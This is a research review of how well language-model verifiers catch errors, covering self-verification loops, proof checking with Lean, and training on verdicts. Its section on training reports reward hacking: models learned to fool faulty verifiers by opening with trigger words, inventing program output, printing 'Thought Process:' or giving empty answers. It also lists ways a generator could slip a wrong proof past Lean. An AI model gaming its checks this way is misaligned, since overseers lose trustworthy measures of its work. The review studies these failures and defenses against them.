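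Wu and Raghunathan tested the method in loops of up to 20 rounds, on about 150 "hard" problems that Qwen3-8B solved less than a fifth of the time and about 150 "hardest" ones that it never solved in 32 attempts. On the hard problems, final accuracy was 20.6% with the untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. On the hardest, accuracy with the trained verifier reached 5.5%, up to twice the untrained result. Accuracy kept rising over the 20 rounds with the trained verifier but soon levelled off with the untrained one.

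Simpler training did much less. Rewarding only correct verdicts helped slightly, and training on transcripts of the teacher's critiques didn't help at all. A version of DeepSeek's meta-verifier method also had little effect, but Wu and Raghunathan had to use GPT-5.2 in place of DeepSeek's meta-verifier, so this wasn't a full test of the method.

The improvement was larger on science questions:

| System | Hardest questions | Hard questions |
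|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verifier | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained self-verifier | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained self-verifier | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, no verifier | 8.9% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, no verifier | 8.0% | 23.6% |

The untrained results fit Lu and colleagues' finding that Qwen3 gains almost nothing from checking itself. With the right training, however, a copy of the same model still found many mistakes, which is evidence against the idea that Qwen3 leaves few to find because it already checks its work while solving.

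Training may have taught the verifier more mathematics and science, making it a stronger model and not just a better checker. Wu and Raghunathan partly addressed this possibility by first training the generator on the same mathematics problems until it stopped improving. A trained verifier still raised the generator's accuracy substantially. A trained verifier with 4 billion parameters also reached 26.4% on the hard problems, almost as much as the 8-billion-parameter one, so the larger size wasn't essential.

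Part of the gain came from the critiques rather than from fewer false positives. When Wu and Raghunathan gave the loop perfect verdicts and changed only the critiques, the trained verifier's critiques added 3.2 points more than the untrained verifier's on the hard problems. Those critiques weren't always sound. In one example, the trained verifier rejected an answer partly for giving the elapsed time as 140 hours, and then gave 140 hours as the correct time.

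This project comes closest of the three to testing false positives on a generator's own mistakes. Wu and Raghunathan report that when the trained and untrained verifiers had accepted the same share of answers, the answers the trained one accepted were three to five times as likely to be correct. But they don't report the false positive rate, which may have fallen by a much smaller factor. If precision rises from 10% to 40% while the number of acceptances stays the same, wrong acceptances fall only from 90 to 60 in every 100. Some of the higher precision must also come from better critiques, which give the verifier more correct answers to accept in later rounds.

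## Does a strong verifier hold up against stronger generators and harder problems?

A verifier can accept a larger share of wrong answers when they come from a stronger generator. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the same verifier accepted 32% of one model's wrong answers to mathematics problems and 83% of another's. Harder problems, by contrast, mainly made verifiers reject more correct answers.

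Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using every model as both generator and verifier. Their 12 benchmarks contained 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 general-knowledge questions and 901 natural-language reasoning questions. Each model answered every problem 64 times. The verifiers then judged eight of each model's answers per problem, half of them correct where possible, and wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The researchers measured each problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all 15 models.

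### Hard problems

As problems got harder, the false negative rate rose steadily, while the false positive rate showed no clear trend. The verifiers tended to solve each problem themselves and compare answers, which fails when they can't solve it.

In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags end up with the same contents if Bob picks either of the two balls of the colour Alice moved. He has six balls to pick from, so the probability is 1/3. A small Qwen model got this right, but GPT-4o, as the verifier, calculated 1/5 and rejected the correct answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false negatives involved a mistake of this kind in its own solution.

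On the hardest three-option questions, comparing the generator's answer with the verifier's own can be worse than guessing. A verifier that always picks a wrong option rejects every correct answer. It also accepts a wrong answer whenever the generator picked the same wrong option, which happens half the time if both choose randomly between the two wrong options.

The false positive rate did rise with difficulty for two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict. They also rejected more correct answers as problems got harder. Most leading models now reason this way, so their results may be a better guide to current verifiers than the main result.

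### Strong generators

Zhou and colleagues tested whether strong models' mistakes are harder to catch only because they occur on harder problems. To hold problem difficulty constant, they used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, and took one wrong answer per problem from each generator. On these problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same trend, including the two reasoning models and the much larger Qwen3-235B.

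The drop from 68% to 17% may be larger than usual because Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer and may share mistakes. Faulty reference answers would also exaggerate the trend. When the reference is wrong, a strong generator is more likely than a weak one to give the correct answer, and a verifier that accepts it is counted as making a false positive. Neither problem seems likely to explain a trend that holds across so many verifiers and three kinds of question.

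Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that weak models make obvious mistakes, while strong models make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it. In their example, two people each choose a number at random from the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that their sum is even. The answer is 13/18, because the sum is even if both numbers are odd or both are 2.

Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but added up all of them, including the one it had called odd, and got a probability of 1. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, solved the problem correctly and rejected the answer. GPT-4o left out the case where both people choose 2 and calculated 25/36 without any further mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B accepted that answer and repeated the false claim that both numbers must be odd. GPT-4o's tidy argument led it to overlook the case of two 2s, which it had counted when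 checking Llama's answer.

A larger analysis supports this explanation. Zhou and colleagues used another model to check wrong solutions from all 15 generators for contradictions, basic mathematical errors and missing final answers. These flaws became less common as the generators got stronger.

This doesn't contradict Stroebl and colleagues' finding that a larger share of weak models' passing programs were wrong, because weak generators also write more wrong answers. If Llama were right 30% of the time and Qwen3-32B 90%, and the verifier never rejected a correct answer, then with the false positive rates above, about 57% of Llama's accepted answers would be correct, compared with 92% of Qwen3-32B's. Qwen3-32B's accepted answers would still be more reliable, but verification would add 27 percentage points for Llama and less than two for Qwen3-32B.

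### When a better verifier helps

Models that were better at solving problems were usually also better at checking answers, but the size of the advantage depended on the problem's difficulty. Zhou and colleagues measured how well models checked answers using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers a verifier accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects.

The relationship between a verifier's own success rate and its balanced accuracy was strongest on problems of medium difficulty, where the two rose steadily together. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off. Among problems that the models solved 20% to 30% of the time on average, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, yet their balanced accuracies differed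 by about 0.1. Once a verifier can solve a problem, its accuracy depends on whether it detects subtle mistakes in another model's solution.

A good verifier can make a weak generator nearly as accurate as a stronger one. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points, a reduction of 75.7%. The smaller model gained more because GPT-4o caught more of its mistakes. This is one of the better cases. Over whole sets of problems, filtering mostly closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator.

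Second, GPT-4o was hardly better as a verifier than Qwen2.5-7B on very easy problems, on the hardest ones, and with strong generators. Neither verifier added much in these cases, at most about ten points and often less, so their similar results don't show that a small verifier is good enough. On reasoning questions in ordinary language, both accepted more than half of the strongest generator's wrong answers, and GPT-4o accepted more of them than Qwen2.5-7B did.

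All of these models are now well behind the frontier, so the error rates themselves are out of date. More recent evidence suggests that verifiers are still less accurate on harder problems, but that the drop is smaller for better verifiers. According to *Checking the Checkers*, general-purpose language models lose about 20 points of accuracy as verifiers on hard items, compared with about 8 for the best systems.

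### Are the remaining mistakes harder to repair?

If stronger models' mistakes are also harder to repair, *c* falls while *f* rises, and both changes make the loop less effective. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* calls this possibility the "error depth hypothesis" and argues that a strong model's mistakes are mostly misreadings or faulty logic, not arithmetic slips.

The evidence comes from three models that each solved the same 500 relatively complex GSM8K problems and then tried to correct their wrong answers:

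| Model | Wrong answers | Corrected in one round | Corrected within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 5 (17%) | 6 (20%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 45 (27%) | 114 (68%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 43 (29%) | 90 (61%) |

The one-round result is weak evidence, because DeepSeek would have matched GPT-3.5 by correcting three more answers. Even if its true repair rate were the same as the other two models', it would correct five or fewer of 30 answers about one time in eight.

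The difference after three rounds is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek's mistakes were deeper. DeepSeek had already solved 94% of the problems, so its mistakes were on the few that remained, while GPT-3.5 also missed many that DeepSeek had solved. The remaining problems may be harder for every model. Any problems with faulty reference answers would also make up a larger share of DeepSeek's 30 errors, and a correct answer to those would still be marked wrong. A fairer test would compare how well the three models correct their mistakes on the same problems, as Zhou and colleagues did for error detection.

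The error types are also inconclusive, because each model classified its own mistakes. Claude 3 Haiku attributed only 37% of its mistakes to calculation, compared with 62% for GPT-3.5, yet both models corrected about the same share of their mistakes in one round. Each model also tried again with a hint based on its own guess about where the error was. DeepSeek then corrected 8 of its 30 wrong answers, while the other two models' repair rates fell to 15% and 13%. Some of DeepSeek's mistakes were evidently repairable with different help, although a difference of three answers is again small.

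A fall in the repair rate *c* affects a loop the same way whether the mistakes are deeper or the problems are harder. We can estimate the joint effect of a lower repair rate and more false positives by combining the one-round repair rates of GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek with Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rates from Zhou and colleagues' experiment. In a loop that stops at the first acceptance and has no false negatives, the weaker generator would eventually fix 36% of its wrong answers and the stronger one 3%. If the stronger generator had the weaker one's repair rate, it would still fix only 5%. The rise in false positives accounts for nearly all of the drop in this example, and it is also much better supported by evidence than a fall in the repair rate.

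### Seven hundred open problems

Research mathematics combines strong generators with very hard problems. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Google DeepMind's Aletheia agent on 700 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. An AI verifier checked the solutions in ordinary language, and human experts then graded the ones it had accepted:

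| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions that the AI verifier accepted | 212 |
| Solutions that experts could clearly grade | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but for a misreading of the problem | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

The verifier's precision was therefore 31.5% if any technically correct solution counts, and 6.5% if it has to answer the intended question.

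Despite these figures, the verifier rejected most of the wrong solutions. The experts graded only accepted solutions, so we don't know how many of the other 488 were correct. If all 488 were wrong, and we leave out the 12 accepted solutions that the experts couldn't clearly grade, about 9% of the solutions were technically correct and the verifier accepted 22% of the wrong ones. These rates describe the whole loop, in which the agent could revise a solution before the verifier accepted it. If half of the solutions had been correct, the same error rates would have given a precision of 82%. The low base rate of correct solutions accounts for most of the difference.

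It also makes high precision very hard to reach. On the same assumption, 675 solutions failed to answer the intended question, and the verifier accepted 187 of them. To get precision above 90%, it could have accepted at most one of them.

A language model can be much stricter than this. The verifier in QED, the proof-writing system from the first section, accepted only 17 of 214 proofs, and experts agreed with all 17. The two systems worked on different problems, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the verifier.

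Only five of the 13 successes appeared to be new solutions, and the other eight problems already had solutions in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that one of these eight, problem 397, had appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems had stayed "open" because they were obscure rather than difficult. The base rate would presumably have been even lower on problems that mathematicians have worked on seriously.

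The 50 solutions to misread problems show a second way for a wrong answer to pass. Their reasoning was valid, so a verifier that looked only for faulty steps would have had no reason to reject them. Sometimes the written problem itself is wrong. The version of problem 75 given to the model asked for an infinite network with certain properties but left out the correct version's limit on the number of points, and the model's network had far too many. Its proof also contained an invalid step. Feng and colleagues repaired the step by adding an assumption, but the repaired proof still answers only the mistranscribed question.

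Dividing a long proof into parts can help a verifier with hard problems. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each proof as short modules in ordinary language, each with its own assumptions and conclusion, and check the modules separately. On competition proofs, this method found about 90% of the errors, no more than the model found when it checked the whole proof at once. On 100 research papers with known errors, it found substantially more than the whole-proof check did. Repeating the check and requiring every run to accept the proof caught more errors but raised more false alarms. The model can still accept a faulty module, so when few of the proofs are correct, even a few false acceptances could outnumber them.

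### What a proof checker removes, and what it leaves

With a proof checker such as Lean, precision does not depend on the base rate, at least for the formal statement. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five models 68 conjectures based on Erdős's problems, chosen for interest and difficulty, and accepted only Lean proofs or disproofs. With one attempt per conjecture, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two and the other models resolved none. Astra's base rate was therefore about 3%, but both solutions the checker accepted were correct. If the checker had accepted 22% of failed attempts, as Aletheia's verifier may have done, about 15 wrong solutions would have passed alongside the two correct ones.

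The checker also has to withstand a generator that exploits loopholes. A submission could prove a slightly different theorem, redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, assume the result as an axiom, or switch off part of Lean's checking. Adamczewski and Bloom used a program called Comparator, which requires the statement and every definition it depends on to match a trusted copy, allows only Lean's standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof from scratch. A stronger generator can't get a wrong proof past these checks by writing more persuasively.

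The drawback of requiring proofs in Lean is more false negatives. A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, often because the argument relies on known results that Lean's library doesn't yet contain. This is becoming less of an obstacle. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that turned two research papers on Erdős problems into complete Lean proofs, including the solution to problem 1051 that Aletheia had found. The system received the target theorems separately, so it didn't have to decide what the papers were meant to prove.

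That decision still needs someone who understands the question. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, an AI system translated 18 of the conjectures into Lean, and Bloom checked each translation. Sometimes the original wording allows several translations. In an earlier project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, an AI agent disproved the statement in problem 741 under one definition of the "density" of a set of numbers and proved it under another. A third version remains open. Lean can check both proofs but can't determine which definition Erdős meant.

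Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much checking is left for people after Lean verifies a proof. They examined ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs were 379 times as long as the statements, so Lean had spared people nearly all of the reading. But the statements used 218 new definitions instead of the standard ones from Lean's library, and an expert has to compare each with its usual meaning. OpenAI's records listed the reviewer as an AI agent.

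Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can ever take over this last check of whether a formal statement matches the informal question. To compare the two, a program would first need a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to check that version too. The argument rules out a proof that the translation is right, but a language model can still judge the translation, as FormalRx does. This brings back false positives, as FormalRx accepted between 16% and 35% of wrong translations.

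*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) collects assessments of OpenAI's ten August results. It identifies no confirmed substantive error in the main results, but notes that human checking of the written proofs is incomplete.

A correct Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the written proof published with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written one. The Lean proof still establishes its own formal statement, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the written proof has to check that step separately, because Lean may not have.

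## What do false positives do when verdicts become training data?

In the loops described so far, each false positive spoiled only one answer. If a developer also trains the generator on the verdicts, a false positive can affect later answers too, because the generator keeps what it learned in training. A refiner that adapts to a verifier within one task doesn't carry that adaptation over to the next.

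The simplest training loop fine-tunes the generator on the answers that the verifier accepted, so a false positive becomes a wrong example to imitate. A corrective loop instead has a stronger teacher model write a replacement for each rejected answer, then trains on the replacements. A false positive never reaches the teacher, so this loop neither teaches the mistake nor corrects it.

Suppose a generator answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 20% of the wrong ones. Training on the accepted answers uses 680 examples, of which 80 (12%) are wrong. Training on a teacher's corrections of the rejected answers uses 320 examples, all of them right if the teacher makes no mistakes, but leaves out the 80 questions whose wrong answers the verifier accepted.

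### Training on accepted answers

The share of wrong labels is one minus the verifier's precision, so it grows quickly on hard problems. In the earlier example, with 5% of answers correct and both error rates at 10%, about two thirds of the labels would be wrong. These would be the generator's own mistakes, which may do more harm than random ones because the generator already tends to make them. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment that replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers and then trained on them. Replacing 10% of the references lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points compared with training on clean references, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8 points.

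Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much a model loses by training on its own verdicts instead of true labels. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which some people always tell the truth, the rest always lie, and the task is to work out who is who. The model wrote several answers to each puzzle and judged each answer several times. The researchers then paired accepted answers with rejected ones and trained the model to make the accepted answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. They also trained an oracle version in the same way, using true labels to form the pairs.

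| Model and training | Before | Own verdicts | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, one round | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B, one round | 31.0% | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B, easy puzzles, then harder ones | 31.0% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B, one round | 47.5% | 51.1% | 53.6% |

The two larger models got about 60% of the gain from true labels, while the smallest got almost none. These figures slightly overstate the benefit of self-verification because they use the best acceptance threshold for each case. Qi and colleagues, however, report a gap of 8 to 13 points for the 4B model, and the upper end compares one round of self-verified training with two stages of oracle training. The gap is about 6 to 8.5 points in a like-for-like comparison.

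The 12B model came closer to the oracle when it also revised its rejected answers and trained on pairs of a rejected draft and an accepted revision. It reached 52.8%, against 53.6% for the oracle, which used true labels but no revision. The oracle might have scored higher with revision.

Wrong labels early in training seem to have done little lasting harm. When the 4B model trained on its own verdicts for the easy puzzles and on true labels for the harder ones, it reached 53.3%, the same as with true labels throughout. In the reverse order, it reached at most 48.0%. Further rounds of self-verified training on the easy puzzles raised the score only from 40.7% to 43.3% and then 44.1%, but using true labels in the third round raised it to 52.6%. Qi and colleagues don't report how much of the gap came from false positives and how much from false negatives.

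### Training on corrections and the error floor

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, studied the corrective loop in a cascade. In a cascade, a cheap model (the student) answers every question, and a stronger model replaces the answers that a verifier rejects. Training the student on those replacements should improve it, so the system needs the stronger model less often.

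The problem is that the training only covers mistakes the verifier can catch. Take the same 1,000 questions, with 400 wrong answers, of which the verifier accepts 80. Suppose each round of training removes half of the mistakes that the verifier catches and has no effect on the others:

| Rounds of training | Student's wrong answers | Rejected | Accepted | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
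| 0 | 400 | 320 | 80 | 20% |
| 1 | 240 | 160 | 80 | 33% |
| 2 | 160 | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| 3 | 120 | 40 | 80 | 67% |
| Limit | 80 | 0 | 80 | 100% |

The student's error rate falls from 40% towards a floor of 8%, which is its initial error rate times the initial false positive rate, or (1 − *p*)*f*. The false positive rate rises even though the verifier hasn't changed, because training removes the mistakes the verifier can catch and leaves the rest. If the teacher is always right, users see an 8% error rate throughout. The loop makes the system cheaper to run but doesn't improve the answers users receive.

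A student that learns to fix one mistake may also stop making similar ones that the verifier misses. Rajput and colleagues tested this in a simulation with a small classifier as the student and a verifier that accepted every answer in one region of the inputs. The initial error rate was 43.8% and the false positive rate 76.4%, giving a predicted floor of 33.4%. Training on corrections brought the users' error rate below that floor, to 24.9%, so much of the learning carried over to mistakes the verifier missed. When the student also trained on its accepted answers, the rate fell only to 29.6%, because some of those answers were wrong. With an oracle verifier, the rate fell to zero.

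The floor in the simulation isn't much evidence for the theory, as Rajput and colleagues acknowledge, because they built in a region that the training could never reach. The simulation is more useful for comparing remedies. Using four verifiers with different blind regions, and rejecting any answer that at least one of them rejected, lowered the users' error rate to 14%. Checking a random 40% of answers against the truth lowered it only to 22%, because many of those checks went to answers the verifier could already judge.

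### A 3% error rate that was really 14% to 32%

Rajput and colleagues also ran the system with real models. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the verifiers were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini. The verifiers received each problem and the student's reasoning but not the answer key. The problems came from GSM8K and the two hardest levels of MATH.

With GPT-4o mini as the verifier on GSM8K, the false positive rate rose from 0.12 for the smallest student to 0.55 for the 14-billion-parameter one. The rates for the three largest students were too close to rank. The trend agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that stronger generators' mistakes are harder to catch, but it is weaker evidence than theirs because the larger students' mistakes were also on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues had controlled for problem difficulty.

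The number of mistakes is also suspiciously high. Rajput and colleagues tested each student on 300 problems, and the confidence interval for the 14B student implies that it got about 80 wrong. Qi and colleagues list the same model at 94.8% on GSM8K, which would mean about 16 wrong out of 300. Some of the extra "mistakes" may have been correct answers that the automatic matching failed to recognise. The verifier would have been right to accept those, so the real false positive rate could be well below 0.55.

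Stronger verifiers accepted far fewer wrong answers. On the hard MATH problems, with the 7B student, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of wrong answers, compared with about 5% for GPT-4.1 and about 9% for GPT-5 mini. GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, and Rajput and colleagues conclude that it achieved its low false positive rate by rejecting too much. That criticism is only partly fair. Of every 100 answers, GPT-4.1 rejected about 37 wrong ones and nine correct ones, a false negative rate of about 15%. Even a perfect verifier would have sent 39 to the stronger model.

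Rajput and colleagues then ran the corrective loop on GSM8K with the 7B student and GPT-4o mini as the verifier. After each round, the verifier judged about 3% of the delivered answers to be wrong, but the true error rate, based on the answer key, ranged from 14% to 32%. Without training, the true error rate was about 13%.

The judged rate was almost bound to behave this way, because the verifier gives the same verdict each time it sees the same answer and so can't reject one it has already accepted. Only the teacher's replacements could count as errors. An operator would need to check a sample of delivered answers by some other means to estimate the real rate.

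No student improved, whichever teacher wrote the corrections (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-32B). The students got worse over successive rounds, until their error rates approached 100%. Rajput and colleagues suggest that training on the hardest problems, in another model's style, broke the students' output format. If so, some of the rise in measured error may again come from correct answers that the matching failed to recognize. The researchers ran each training experiment with a single random seed, so another run could give different results, although chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 3% and 14–32%.

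The error floor remains untested on real models because no student improved. The theory describes a loop that removes the mistakes it can detect, whereas these loops added new ones. It also seems too early to conclude that corrective training can't work for small models. Rajput and colleagues trained only two students, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and mixing easier problems into the training might have avoided the collapse.

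### Random errors in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses both accepted and rejected answers. In the usual method, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. A false positive gives a wrong answer the same reward as a correct one.

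On average, a correct answer receives *J* = 1 − *m* − *f* more reward than a wrong one, where *J* is the Youden index from the section on resampling. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that if errors are random, the model gets worse when *J* is negative and improves when *J* is positive, with noise only slowing the improvement.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and flipping the verdicts at chosen rates. Unlike most studies, theirs varied false positives and false negatives separately. The model started at 12.8%, and these are the average accuracies over five runs:

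| *f* | *m* | *J* | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The two middle rows have the same *J*, but the model gained 3.2 points with only false negatives and 1.8 with only false positives. Rad and colleagues say this supports their formula for how fast the model learns late in training, but the formula predicts faster learning when there are no false negatives.

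Their equation for the early stage explains the result better. If the model solves each problem 13% of the time, a verifier with *f* = 0.7 and no false negatives gives only about 17% of its rewards to correct answers. A verifier with *m* = 0.7 and no false positives gives few rewards, but all of them go to correct answers. The equation divides *J* by the spread of the rewards, which makes the push towards correct answers about 2.3 times as strong with the second verifier. Once most answers are correct, the first verifier gives the stronger push. So false positives should harm training most when the model is mostly wrong, which is also when they reduce precision most.

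In other experiments, training was even more tolerant of wrong verdicts. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of answers. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the final score was within one point of the 89.0% from clean training. With 30%, it was about two points lower. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, and large losses appeared only at 40% and above.

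This type of noise is unusually easy to tolerate. Reversing a whole group reverses the direction of its update, so if 20% of groups are reversed, correct updates still outnumber wrong ones by four to one. Plesner and colleagues also redrew the reversals every time the model saw a problem, so no wrong program kept earning rewards. When they reversed the results of individual answers instead, 10% noise lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%. They also tried unequal rates of false positives and false negatives. But with their method of adding noise, swapping the two rates gave the same mix of updates, so they couldn't tell which type of error was worse.

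Results with actual language models as verifiers were less reassuring. When a 30-billion-parameter judge replaced the tests, the best score was 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 70.4% and then declined, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct results, but a larger share of the results the smaller one accepted were wrong. Each judge was used in only one run, but false positives are the most likely explanation for the gap.

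False negatives can also hurt training. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which a rule-based checker rejected correct answers because of their format, and correcting those verdicts raised accuracy after training from 51.8% to 54.5%.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A real verifier tends to repeat its mistakes on the same kind of input, so the model can learn what gets past it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic verifier errors by training two small models on sums of decimal numbers. Random false positives and random false negatives, at rates of 20% and 50%, mostly just delayed learning.

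Systematic false negatives did the same, even in an extreme case. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and the other model, OLMo, learned to repeat words, which confused the language detector. Both still had to get the sum right to earn a reward, so they kept learning arithmetic. If the verifier had rejected every correct answer to a whole class of problems, they couldn't have found a way around it.

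Systematic false positives let the models earn rewards for incorrect sums. One verifier accepted any answer close enough to the true one. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every answer, and the models stopped improving because identical rewards gave no signal about which answers in a group were better.

Another verifier accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, so its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% after clean training. When the word was "python", the model learned to write a program and invent the output, and accuracy collapsed to 0.6%. Egashira and colleagues suspected that the behaviour that came with each word caused the difference, and tested this by rewarding various three-word phrases. When a phrase was common before training, accuracy tended to level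 off if answers containing it had been better than average, and to collapse if they had been worse.

The false positive rate at the start of training predicted these outcomes poorly. When Egashira and colleagues made the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the true answer, it accepted fewer wrong answers at first but did more damage, probably because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

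Language models used as judges can have similar weaknesses. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which a judge tended to accept any response that opened like reasoning, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

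Not every persistent false positive leads to this. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of each of three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on MBPP tasks. One version earned rewards by passing the roughly three original tests per task, and the other by passing about a hundred extra tests. For the main model, the weaker tests inflated training rewards by 8.4 points. But on new tasks, always scored with the extra tests, the two versions differed by only 0.2 points, and the analysis rules out an average loss of more than about 0.75 points.

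The weak tests did reward bad code. Zhang checked all 2,821 of the main model's programs that had been rewarded but failed the extra tests, and 48% were wrong. The rest had failed for reasons such as faults in the extra tests or unclear instructions. The share of false positives didn't grow over the 400 steps, and the untrained models already produced the same wrong programs. It seems the models never found a general way to pass the tests with wrong code. A bug that gets past the tests for one task usually won't help with another, whereas "python" worked on every sum. Larger models or longer training might still find something that works more widely.

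This distinction explains most of the disagreement between results that show little harm from false positives and results that show serious harm. *Checking the Checkers* reviewed 58 studies and concluded that whether a model can find and repeatedly trigger a verifier's error matters more than how often the error occurs. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, and few of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters.

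Occasional access to a reliable verifier can limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues used an oracle verifier for some training steps and the faulty verifier for the rest. In the runs that had levelled off, using the oracle once every ten steps restored most of the lost progress. The runs that had collapsed needed it every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the behaviour that fooled the faulty verifier and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

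## When is a stronger verifier worth its cost?

A stronger verifier usually costs more to run. It also rejects more wrong drafts, so the loop has to pay for more revisions. To compare two verifiers, we can divide what each adds to the bill by what it adds to accuracy:

cost per extra correct answer = (cost of one check + share of drafts rejected × cost of one revision) / gain in accuracy.

The gain is the one-round gain from the earlier section on verifier errors. The formula doesn't include the cost of the first draft because the system generates that draft with or without a verifier.

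### The price of one more correct answer

Suppose 40% of drafts are correct, and the refiner repairs 15% of the wrong drafts it receives and breaks half of the correct ones. Both verifiers reject 5% of correct drafts, and one revision costs 1 unit.

| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cost of one check | 0.2 | 2 |
| Share of drafts rejected | 32% | 56% |
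| Total cost per draft | 0.52 | 2.56 |
| Gain in accuracy | 3.5 points | 7.1 points |
| Cost per extra correct answer | about 15 | about 36 |

The figure of 36 units per extra correct answer is too low for an upgrade from the weak verifier to the strong one, because the weak verifier would have supplied the first 3.5 points anyway. The other 3.6 points require an additional 2.04 units per draft, or about 57 units per extra correct answer. The weak verifier is therefore the better choice for someone who values a correct answer at 40 units, even though 40 is more than 36.

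How many units the verifier upgrade takes per extra correct answer depends heavily on the refiner. It would take about 19 if the refiner repaired 45% of wrong drafts, and about 170 if it repaired 5%. Improving the refiner can also be a better choice than upgrading the verifier. With the weak verifier and a 45% repair rate, the gain is 12.5 points at about 4 units each, which is a larger gain than the strong verifier achieves with the original refiner. A better generator leaves fewer wrong drafts to catch, so the upgrade takes more units per extra correct answer, about 107 when 70% of drafts are correct.

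Longer loops increase the strong verifier's advantage. If the loop continues until the verifier accepts a draft, and all rates stay constant, the total gain is 6.8 points with the weak verifier and 33.6 with the strong one. The upgrade then costs about 31 units per extra correct answer instead of 57. The actual cost will usually be higher than 31 because repair rates tend to fall over successive rounds.

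The calculations so far give a wrong answer a value of zero. If a wrong answer does harm, each repair prevents that harm as well as adding a correct answer. In the one-round case, the upgrade is then worthwhile when the value of a correct answer plus the harm of a wrong one exceeds 57 units. If a correct answer is worth 40 units, the harm must be more than 17 units.

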